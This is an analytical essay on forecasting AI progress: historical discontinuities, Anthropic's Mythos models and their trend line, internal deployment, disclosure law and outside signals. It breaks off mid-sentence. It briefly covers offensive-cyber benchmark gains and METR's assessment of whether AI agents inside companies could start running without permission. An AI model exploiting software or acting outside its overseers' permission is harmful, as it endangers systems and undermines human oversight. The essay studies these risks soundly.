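The search was unfinished when AI Impacts applied it to AGI. AI Impacts had by then verified around five discontinuities of more than ten years, and called the base rate "extremely low". That wording looks a bit strong given the later count, though ten events are still not many for such a wide search. Neither count includes measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, is infinitely more progress than all the years before it, but that isn't very informative. AI had a smaller jump in 2007, when a single advance on one rating list for chess programs was worth a bit over five years of progress.

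AI Impacts also considered reasons why AGI might be an exception. Intelligence might depend on one simple idea that somebody could discover in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and rarely caused a large discontinuity. Software is also easy to copy, so a new system could run on a huge number of machines soon after its developer finishes it. But the copies usually replace a program that was only slightly worse, as when people install a new audio player. AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing, though it considers the question open.

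The audio player reply depends on people already using the slightly worse program, which they aren't if the developer hasn't released the last few versions.

### Secrecy and physics in 1945

The United States tested the first nuclear explosive on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later it dropped a nuclear bomb on Hiroshima that weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of some 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Per kilogram, the bomb released about 3,400 times as much energy as TNT, while the best chemical explosives of the time were less than twice as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

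The atomic bomb surprised almost everyone outside the Manhattan Project because the government had kept the project secret. If newspapers had covered it every day, readers would have known about the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942 and the factories that made the bomb's fuel. They would still have seen no improvement in the most powerful working explosive until the first bomb test on 16 July 1945. The jump would have come 21 days earlier for them than Hiroshima did for the public, but it would have been just as large.

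The reason is a threshold in the physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let each split cause $k$ further splits on average. After $n$ rounds, one split has grown to

$$N = k^{\,n}$$

If $k$ is 0.9, the reaction dies out after about ten splits in total. If $k$ is 2, the eightieth round alone splits about $10^{24}$ atoms, roughly half a kilogram of uranium, within about a millionth of a second. The formula resembles the one for finishing a long task, but here the energy released jumps, not just a score that somebody chose.

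Even so, the size of the jump depends on what is measured. AI Impacts found no clear discontinuity in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on costs was weak. Destroying a city in a single raid was also not new. In March 1945, American bombers had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with ordinary incendiaries.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the problem of hindsight

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued for years about whether powerful AI will arrive suddenly, like the atomic bomb, or gradually, like most other technologies. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls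 this a slow takeoff, but it would be far faster than any growth in history. He expects jumps mainly in fields where few people have been working, because a crowded field leaves few large improvements for one team to find.

Yudkowsky expects thresholds, and his best-known example is human evolution. Human brains are three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees and have much the same design, yet only humans have been to the Moon. A modest improvement in the brain seems to have had an enormous effect. AI Impacts counters that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans do so well. A process that did select for them might have given chimp-sized brains humanlike but somewhat weaker abilities. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared inventions rather than to individual intelligence.

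Yudkowsky also complains that gradualists can always find a crude precursor after the fact. Radioactive materials had been releasing nuclear energy in laboratories since the 1890s, and gliders flew before the Wright brothers' aeroplane. With enough of these examples, anyone can draw a smooth curve through any invention, and a theory that fits every possible history predicts nothing. This seems right to me as a criticism of hindsight, but it doesn't

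 refute a gradualist who names the measure in advance. A precursor counts if people were already using it for the same job and it was already on the trend line. Radium fails this test, because nobody used it as an explosive.

In late 2021 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, so someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour his view by about two to one on this evidence. But a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal level a year earlier, one point short of gold. The last step was therefore small, and Christiano may have misjudged the speed of progress rather than its smoothness.

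Secrecy complicates his argument in the same way that AI Impacts' reply about audio players does. The slightly worse AI may exist, as he predicts, but only inside a company.

### The bend in Anthropic's trend line

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented candidate for a real jump in recent AI. To measure it, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the public and internal benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak, and Anthropic warns that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

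Anthropic then plotted its models over time, keeping only those that had raised its best score. It picked one model as a breakpoint, fitted a straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean the pace hadn't changed. Anthropic tried three breakpoints. The lowest ratio was 1.86, with the break at Opus 4.5, where the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. The highest was 4.3, with the break at Opus 4.6, where it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

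The range is wide because the later line has very little data. When the break is at Opus 4.6, that line depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only two months later. Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, since few benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a strong model precisely. Anthropic calls the error bars "quite large".

The newest model on a chart might always seem to bend the line, perhaps because a developer tests it most thoroughly or because later benchmarks change the older scores. To check for this, Anthropic recalculated all the scores for each earlier release date, using only the data available then. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how much the ratio changed. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method.

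Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and described the jump in a simpler way. In the system card for that model, it fitted one line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, which is worth

$$\frac{5.8}{13.6}\ \text{years} \approx 5.1\ \text{months}$$

Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, within the error bars. "Five months ahead of trend" is easier to interpret than a slope ratio because it doesn't depend on the faster pace continuing.

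### Did AI speed up its own development?

Anthropic thinks that earlier Claude models did not do much of the work on Mythos Preview. If they had, Mythos Preview's own help might make the next model better still, and progress would keep accelerating. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind the model, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic keeps the details secret, although it gave some external reviewers more information.

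Anthropic also followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

The numbers are more open to dispute. In an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic calculates that this makes overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimates that speeding up the work fourfold would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

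These estimates are further apart than they look. Suppose that progress grows as a fixed power of productivity:

$$\text{progress multiplier} = u^{\,\varepsilon}$$

Here $u$ is the productivity multiplier, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much of it reaches overall progress. Greenblatt's figures imply an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4, so a productivity gain of less than sixfold would double the pace. Anthropic's imply 0.19, so a fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. We can't tell from the poll which estimate is closer, and people answering a quick question may not judge their own productivity well.

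Either way, the effect would appear mainly in later models, because Mythos Preview could not have helped with work that Anthropic had finished before staff got access to it.

### What the next Claude models showed

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May, about three months after staff began using Mythos Preview. On a reduced set of 11 benchmarks, its AECI was 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7. This gain of 1.4 points in six weeks almost exactly matches the old trend line. If Mythos Preview was greatly accelerating Anthropic's research, the benefit had not yet reached the Opus models.

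Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic gave it 161.3 points, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Nine weeks at the old pace would have added 2.3 points, and the actual gain was 2.4, so Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic concludes that the old trend continued, "simply shifted up", and that this is inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

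The 95% interval for Mythos 5's score runs from 157.3 to 165.4. If Anthropic had doubled its old pace after Mythos Preview, we would expect a score of about 163.6, well inside the interval. At 48 points a year, roughly the pace during the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, we would expect 167, which is outside it. So the result is good evidence that Anthropic didn't keep up the pace of those two months, but it doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration.

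The simplest explanation for two parallel lines is that the Mythos models are larger. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes the excess to size and treats the distance between the lines as a rough measure of how much the larger class gained. On this view, the slope ratio compared a new class of larger models with a line made from smaller ones. Greenblatt has speculated that Anthropic scaled up or improved pretraining in particular, which would also fit.

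Opus 5, from July, is harder to explain by size alone. Anthropic rates it below Fable 5 overall but finds its AI research abilities comparable to Mythos 5's, and on many tests it equals or beats both. A model that matched Mythos 5 in late July would be about four points above the old line. If Opus 5 comes close to that, some of what improved the Mythos models has also improved the smaller class.

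### A larger jump in hacking

Mythos Preview's lead varies widely between tests. The table gives results that Anthropic published with Opus 4.8, all without safeguards. ExploitBench and the Firefox test require a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, while CyberGym requires it to reproduce a flaw from a description.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
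| AECI, 11 benchmarks | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 |
| CyberGym, solved at first try | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench, points out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| Firefox, full exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

On CyberGym, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview is smaller than the one between the two Opus models. On the Firefox test, it is eight times as large. But the Firefox test exaggerates the difference. Anthropic found that almost every successful attempt by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs, whichever crash it started from. A model that learns to exploit either bug can succeed in most attempts at once. Mythos Preview stayed ahead when Anthropic removed both bugs, so its advantage wasn't limited to them.

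Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the trend since early 2025. It estimates that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend even at the low end of its interval, but the two intervals overlap, so the exact gap between the models is uncertain.

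The 7-month figure applies to the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Some of the sceptics' comparisons used an early checkpoint that was only about level with GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's later training evidently helped.

The later Mythos models have kept this lead over the Opus line, so it was not a fluke in one model's results. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview finished 29.2% of its runs and Mythos 5 finished 36.7%, compared with 16.6% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in its cyber tests and beat Opus 5 on almost all of them.

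### Did Anthropic leap ahead or catch up?

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, read the April results differently. He used Claude to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and concluded that Anthropic had mostly caught up with its rivals. But his conversion gives Claude 3 Opus a score that doesn't match Epoch's, and any conversion is doubtful because the two scales are weakly linked.

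Epoch's scores support him without any conversion. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, Opus 4.6 scored 156 in February 2026, and an OpenAI model from 5 March scored 160. Opus 4.7 scored 157 in April and ranked third. At a pace of 14 points a year, Anthropic's public models were then about three months behind OpenAI's. Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, came out in June and scored 161.0, still just behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

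On Epoch's index, Anthropic's public models gained 5 points in the 124 days from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, or about 15 points a year, so there is no clear acceleration even in Anthropic's own models. On Anthropic's index, they gained about 10 points over the same period, or 31 a year. The two indexes can't both be accurate measures of general ability. Anthropic's internal tests may capture improvements that public benchmarks miss, or Anthropic may improve most at the things it tests internally. Epoch's revisions of old scores could also shift the comparison by a point or so.

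The field kept a steady pace for most of this time. Epoch estimated that the public frontier grew by about 15 points a year using data to December 2025, and by 14 using data to the start of September 2026. A company that starts out behind can jump without changing this rate, so the steady growth doesn't refute Anthropic's result. But it is evidence against the idea that AI progress in general sped up severalfold in the spring of 2026.

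### Matching the dates

It is reasonable to plot Mythos Preview at 24 February, when staff were using it, rather than at 7 April only if the other models are also dated by internal use. Mythos Preview gained about 8 points, measured from the old line at Opus 4.6. The table shows how fast that gain was under different dates. The last two rows assume a first-use date for Opus 4.6 because Anthropic hasn't published one.

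| Dates used | Days between models | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Opus 4.6, announcement of Mythos Preview | 61 | 48 |
| Release of Opus 4.6, first internal use of Mythos Preview | 19 | 155 |
| First internal use of both, Opus 4.6 used for 21 days before release | 40 | 74 |
| First internal use of both, Opus 4.6 used for 42 days before release | 61 | 48 |

Mixing the two kinds of date more than triples the apparent pace, because it removes Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use but not Opus 4.6's.

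The same correction applies to the distance from the trend line. Mythos Preview was about 156 days ahead by public dates. If staff used the earlier models for an average of $\ell$ days before release, its lead by internal dates is

$$156 + (42 - \ell)\ \text{days}$$

The lead grows to six months if internal use began two weeks before release, and shrinks to three and a half months if it began three months before. For release timing to explain the whole lead, $\ell$ would have to be 198 days. Anthropic would then have been using Opus 4.6 internally by late July 2025, four months before it released the previous model, Opus 4.5. That is hard to believe, so at least part of the lead is probably real, if AECI measures ability correctly.

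Each score also has to be plotted at the date of the version tested. Staff received an early version on 24 February, but the score 5.8 points above the line came from a later version. Plotting that score at the earlier date would count improvements Anthropic hadn't made yet. Using freeze dates would avoid this problem, but we know only that Mythos Preview's must fall somewhere in those 42 days.

The general public saw the jump with Fable 5, which brought roughly five months of extra progress. As with the bomb, people outside experienced a real advance and the end of a period of secrecy at the same time, although Anthropic had published its test results in April.

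### Telling the causes apart

The models that follow a leap are the best guide to its cause, as long as we know when the developer finished them.

| Cause of the leap | Later models by release date | The same models by freeze date |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative score | Fall back to the old line | Fall back to the old line |
| Shorter release lag | Stay above it by the same amount | Were on it all along |
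| One-off advance | Stay above it by the same amount | Stay above it by the same amount |
| Lasting acceleration | Move further above it | Move further above it |

A long release interval isn't in the table because it doesn't put a model above the line at all.

Staying above the old trend line does not prove a real advance, because a developer that permanently cuts its release lag by five months also raises its public trend line by five months of progress. Telling the two apart requires consistent internal dates. The Mythos models best fit a one-off advance, perhaps with some acceleration hidden within the error bars.

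Distinguishing a one-off advance from an acceleration takes time. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year, its models would rise above the shifted line by only 1.1 points a month. Each score has an error of about 4 points either way, so it would take at least three or four months for one model to exceed the line by more than the error. Several models above the line would be stronger evidence of an acceleration than one, because their errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction.

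Other developers' results help show how widespread an advance is. If a technique spreads or several companies get much more computing power, their models should rise above their own earlier trends within a few months of each other. If one company's models rise above their trend but the public frontier hardly changes, that company has probably caught up with its competitors. In cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 was also ahead of trend, which suggests that part of that advance was not unique to Anthropic.

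The measures should also be as independent as possible. AECI and Epoch's index use the same formula and much of the same data, so even if they agreed, they would be weaker evidence than two independent measures. Time horizons, results on new tests that no developer has trained for, and the experience of outside users would add more independent evidence.

Epoch AI gives 173 as the best score of any model it tracks, which may be a new candidate for these tests. At 14 points a year from GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3 in April 2026, the frontier wouldn't reach that score until February 2027. A revision of the scale could account for some of the difference, and a single high score could have any of the causes in the table. The next few releases from several companies should show whether the frontier stays that far ahead of the trend.

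## What can outsiders learn before a release?

People often have to judge a developer's progress before later releases can show what caused a leap. They rely on what the developer discloses and on evidence of its work from other sources. The table ranks these signals by how directly they show what an unreleased model can do.

| Signal, most direct first | What outsiders can learn | How far the developer can shape it |
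|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with access to internal models | Results of independent tests | Partly, by withdrawing or withholding details |
| Unnamed models on comparison sites | How a model answers the visitors' own questions | A lot, by choosing the model and the moment |
| Company risk reports and system cards | The company's own results | A lot, by choosing the tests and redactions |
| Results without a product | One impressive ability | Almost completely |
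| Leaks | Usually that a model exists | Little, unless the company is the source |
| Legally required summaries | Nothing, if the regulator keeps them confidential | A lot, since the company writes them |
| Prediction markets on releases | A likely date | Indirectly, through its schedule and hints |
| Data-centre construction | How much computing power a company will have | Very little |

Developers can easily shape most of the signals that directly show a model's ability. A data center construction site is hard to fake, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about the model that will run there. Independent evaluation comes closest to being both direct and hard to manipulate.

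### What the law requires

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must assess the risk of catastrophe from its own internal use of these models. It must send a summary of any assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses. The section doesn't require the developer to disclose when staff first used a model or how that model compares with the public version. The developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which here means making it available to a third party.

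The public doesn't see the quarterly summaries. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers submit them confidentially. A companion section of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, limits access to officials who need to know and exempts the summaries from California's public records act. Cal OES must also produce a yearly report, first due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but it will cover only critical safety incidents and won't name the companies. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the reporting form includes a question about whether it involved internal use.

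The law may still help forecasters a little, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that chooses to describe its internal models in public therefore has more reason to be accurate. The ban doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same rules on internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws. New York also requires confidential quarterly summaries, but it allows only 72 hours for reporting most incidents. Large developers must register with the state and renew every two years. Officials can learn from the registrations which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have.

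Pistillo explains that it is unsettled whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment. Kwon and Casper think it usually does, because a company that uses a model internally normally connects it to tools and other software, and one of the Act's recitals treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market.

The EU's code of practice sets more detailed rules for companies that sign it. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop or test other models. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. But Kwon and Casper point out that detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures, and the public would see even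 less. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from the recital, because if internal use counts as putting a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well, though the public would still see less of it than the AI Office.

All these rules leave a lot to the companies. California and New York require a developer to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and gives it new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but neither law requires an early update if the developer considers each change too small to matter. The regulator also has no independent way to check the quarterly summary.

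A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights. However, officials can only ask about models they know of, and they would see no sign of a model used only inside a company. The bill would also ban deploying a model without complying, but the ban would apply only once the model leaves the company.

Quarterly reporting is slow compared with the recent gaps between a model's first internal use and its release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If the company had reported every 90 days, on a schedule unrelated to its releases, a regulator that received honest and complete summaries would have had a 42/90, or 47%, chance of learning about the model before the public did.

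### The risk report of 24 February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February and introduced public risk reports every three to six months, with redactions. Anthropic published the first report the same day. Staff also got the first early version of Mythos Preview that day, but the report did not cover it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report's claims apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

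Anyone who read the report that day to learn how capable Anthropic's models were therefore got outdated information. It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its own rules. The policy requires a risk report to cover every public model, but an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". At a minimum, this includes any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once Anthropic makes that determination, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes the earlier analysis.

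If Anthropic had made that decision on 24 February, the discussion would have been due by 26 March. Anthropic published it on 7 April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which met the 30-day deadline if the decision was made on or after 8 March. The policy sets no deadline for the decision itself, so a company can follow the 30-day rule and still publish months after its staff began using a model.

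*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* examines whether the requirement applied and finds its wording too ambiguous to settle the question. Two facts suggest it applied. Anthropic concluded in April that the risk of harmful actions by the model itself was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and staff were using the model widely, including as an autonomous agent. But a slightly higher risk may not be a significant one, and wide use may not amount to fully autonomous research.

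According to the post, there is a stronger case under a different rule, which requires the same discussion as soon as Anthropic publicly deploys a much more capable model. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before 7 April, when access became wider but was still restricted. Anthropic seems to have counted that wider access as a public deployment, a term the policy doesn't define. The post sees no principled reason why the earlier access shouldn't count too.

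Anthropic's rule uses risk to decide which internal models to report on, which makes sense for a safety policy. A forecaster would prefer a rule based on capability, since a model can be months ahead of the public ones without being much more dangerous. Mythos Preview turned out to be about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, but under the policy that lead alone didn't require Anthropic to report on it in February.

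Anthropic's August report was more informative. It ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, and discussed two unreleased models. Anthropic keeps Model 2 for its own work. Model 1, according to thezvi, is broadly similar to the Mythos models and not meant for wide use even inside the company. The report covered events up to 15 July, so its information was at least two weeks old when it was published.

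### Evaluators inside the companies

A company's account of its own models is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. METR reviewed the part of the February report on whether AI was automating Anthropic's research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey behind that conclusion for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions.

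METR has also tested internal models itself. In its assessment of February and March 2026, it could read the models' unedited reasoning and received private information about the pace of progress at the four companies. METR describes this as an assessment of companies rather than particular models, so that it can repeat it on a regular schedule whether or not a release is near. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the published report among its work from March to June, so the public could read about these models within about three and a half months of the assessment's end on 16 March.

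The companies could not veto the report, but they kept considerable control over its contents. Each could withdraw any time before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have disclosed the company's participation. Each could also ask METR to remove or anonymise private details, which METR had to do, and METR mentioned these changes only if they seemed highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend or that mattered little to the result.

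These concessions matter more for forecasting than for METR's main question, which was whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission. Forecasters may need details about the pace of progress that are irrelevant to that question. Companies can also withdraw silently, so if only three appear in the next report, readers won't know whether the fourth declined the invitation or dropped out after seeing its results.

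### How disclosure could improve

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common format for reports that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. A developer would write one whenever it starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would explain why this is safe. The reports would include scores on tests of advanced abilities, measures of how much the model contributes to research, and a comparison of how much it and public models help with dangerous tasks. The part about how employees might misuse or steal a model would go only to regulators, because it could guide employees who want to do this.

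Charnock and colleagues want companies to report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The companies would publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. One of the four top priorities is a broad description of how internal models differ in ability from public ones, which would roughly show how far ahead the internal models are. Charnock and colleagues also suggest asking companies what share of their internal computing goes to their internal models. A sudden increase could be an early sign that one of those models had become much more useful.

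The same paper includes a possible question about how long each internal model had been in use, but gives it lower priority than questions about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That ranking is reasonable if the aim is safety, but for estimating release lags, the date of first internal use would be more useful than the answers to most of the other questions. Disclosing the date once the model is public would also reveal few technical secrets.

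One objection to more disclosure is that news of a large shift of computing power towards research could push competitors to do the same. Frequent testing also takes time and money. Charnock and colleagues mention METR's concern that a company required to publish its findings may stop looking closely for bad ones. Summaries, delays and confidential channels can reduce the risk of provoking competitors, but confidential channels don't help the public make forecasts.

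Verifying what developers report is the hardest part. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a record that others can later hold against them. This deterrent works better for claims that outsiders can eventually check, such as the abilities of a model that is later released, than for claims about a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper point to stricter practices in other industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must send regulators detailed plans before starting trials.

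### Traces outside the official reports

Developers sometimes put an unreleased model on a public comparison site, where visitors see answers from two unidentified models and vote for the better one. In the spring of 2024, strong models with names such as "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the site now called LMArena. People guessed they might be GPT-4.5 or even GPT-5. One of them was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May. Visitors had noticed that a new model was coming, but they had no good way to measure it. GPT-4o was only slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo on the ECI. A developer can also test several variants and release only the one voters like best, or none.

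Companies have less control over leaks. News of the Mythos Preview leak came 30 days after staff first used the model and 12 days before the announcement. Outsiders learned that the model existed and that Anthropic considered it a "step change", but they had to wait for the test results. The reports about Q* gave a much longer warning of o1, but they probably described unfinished research, as early leaks tend to do.

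A developer may also announce a result without offering the system that achieved it, as OpenAI did with its olympiad model in 2025. The result shows that the company had a system that could solve those problems, but not what the system cost to run or how well it did on other tasks. The company chooses which results to announce. If it tries a new model in twenty fields and publishes only the best result, outsiders will overestimate the average improvement even though the published result is accurate.

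Data centres are too large to hide, and companies need permits and power connections long before they switch on the machines. Epoch AI uses satellite images and public documents to estimate how much power the largest sites will have and when. These estimates can give a year or more of warning that a company will be able to train a bigger model. They can't show whether it will do so, because the same chips can serve customers or run many small experiments. OpenAI, for example, did not put its growing capacity into one huge training run for GPT-5, which broke the earlier pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute.

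On prediction markets, people bet on questions such as whether a company will release a certain model by the end of the month. The price of a bet that pays one dollar is roughly the probability traders give the event, so a price of 20 cents means about 20%. The price is a convenient summary of all the other signals because traders use them to make their bets, but treating it as separate evidence would count those signals twice.

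Some traders also know more than the public. OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. Insider trades can make a price more accurate because they reflect facts that other traders don't have. But an outsider who sees a price jump from 20 to 60 cents can't tell whether the buyer was an employee or a confident gambler, since a single gambler can move the price that far in a market with little money in it.

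Bettors in these markets also predict when a model will be released, not what it will be able to do, and the rules of each bet determine what counts as a release. A bet in March 2026 that Anthropic would release Mythos Preview by mid-April could have won or lost, depending on whether access for selected partners counted.

### What silence means

Often none of these signals appears. Suppose a company that normally releases something every few months has released nothing for half a year. It may be working on a hidden rewrite, it may be doing normal work that happens to be slow, or its project may have stalled. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation $i$ after the silence:

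$$P(i \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{P(i)\,P(\text{silence} \mid i)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P(\text{silence} \mid j)}$$

The table uses assumed numbers. The product in the fourth column is the numerator of the fraction, and the three products add up to 0.38.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of six silent months | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rewrite | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 42% |
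| Normal work | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Stalled project | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 42% |

The silence has more than doubled the probability of a rewrite, and it has raised the probability of a stalled project by the same factor. An enthusiast who expects a rewrite and a sceptic who expects a stalled project can both correctly say that it supports their view. It also makes an ordinary next release less likely.

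This changes the spread of a forecast's possible outcomes more than their average. Suppose a rewrite would add 20 points, normal work 7 and a stalled project none. The expected gain rises only from 8.2 points to 9.5, while the standard deviation, which measures the spread, grows from 6.5 to 9.2.

The result depends heavily on how often the company usually releases models. If it usually releases one once a year, six months of silence are quite likely during normal work. If that probability is 0.7 instead of 0.1, normal work is still the most likely explanation at 57%, and the other two have 22% each. The same silence is much stronger evidence against normal work if the developer had been releasing a model every two months.

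Longer silence eventually stops supporting the optimistic explanation, because rewrites end while a stalled project can produce no news indefinitely. Suppose the chance of eighteen silent months is 0.2 for a rewrite, 0.001 for normal work and 0.7 for a stalled project. Updating from the original probabilities gives a 78% chance that the project has stalled and a 22% chance that it is being rewritten.

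To tell a coming leap from a failure sooner, a forecaster needs evidence that is more likely in one case than in the other. An executive's promise of a great improvement is little help if executives make such promises in both cases. A strong unnamed model on a comparison site is better evidence. After six silent months, the chance of seeing one might be 50% during a rewrite or normal work but only 10% if the project has stalled. If so, seeing one would raise the probability of a rewrite from 42% to 63% and lower that of a stalled project to 13%.

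## Why can deployment lag far behind a working internal version?

Even with solid proof that a developer has a working version, outsiders can't tell when they will be able to use it. A system first does the task once, then does it reliably. Next, a regulator or the developer itself permits people to use it without the old precautions. Finally, the system does the task for many customers in many places. These four milestones can be years apart.

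Forecasts often fail because they use the first working version to predict the date of wide deployment. Suppose a forecaster sees a working version in January and gives it an 80% chance of becoming reliable in time, a 70% chance of then getting permission, and a 60% chance of then expanding before the year ends. Each step looks likely, but the chance of all three is about 34%.

On Tesla's earnings call in July 2020, Elon Musk said he was "very confident" that the functionality of Full Self-Driving (FSD) would be complete by the end of the year, "because I'm literally driving it", according to Rev's transcript. His evidence was his own test build, which could almost drive him from home to work without interventions, even through construction. Tesla had also planned to have a million robotaxis by the end of 2020, and Musk insisted that summer that this was still achievable, according to Electrek's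 *Elon Musk*.

Even a perfect commute would have been weak evidence of reliability. If a system has no failures in $n$ miles, a statistical rule of thumb puts its failure rate below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If the commute were 20 miles and the car had completed it 100 times without help, those 2,000 miles would show only that it needed help less than about once every 667 miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, managed 17,311 miles between interventions in 2023, according to *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing* (Hetzner, 2025). To show that his car was as reliable, Musk would have needed about 2,600 commutes in a row without help.

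### The march of nines

Later in the same call, Musk said that after the new software came out there would be "a long March of Nines", and that this would be "the real work". The nines are the digits of the success rate. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, one that succeeds 99% of the time has two, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. Adding a nine means eliminating nine tenths of the remaining failures, and Musk expected each to take a massive amount of work.

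If a car drives $M$ miles on average between failures, and the failures come at random, its chance of completing a trip of $d$ miles without one is

$$P = e^{-d/M}$$

The table applies this to 10-mile trips. The last column assumes 51,000 trips a day, about what Waymo provided in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

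| Miles between failures | Success on a 10-mile trip | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 78% | 11,300 |
| 724 | 98.6% | 700 |
| 17,311 | 99.94% | 29 |
| 724,000 | 99.9986% | 0.7 |

A passenger who takes ten rides will probably see no failure in any of the last three rows, but the company running the service would notice the difference between those rows every day.

The figures of 40 and 724 miles come from a website where Tesla drivers report how FSD performs. In January 2025 Musk praised its latest results, which showed that highway miles per critical intervention had risen from 85 on version 12.5 to 724 on version 13.2 in about half a year. "This is what exponential improvement looks like," he wrote. If reliability grows by a factor $g$ in every period $\tau$, an $R$-fold improvement takes

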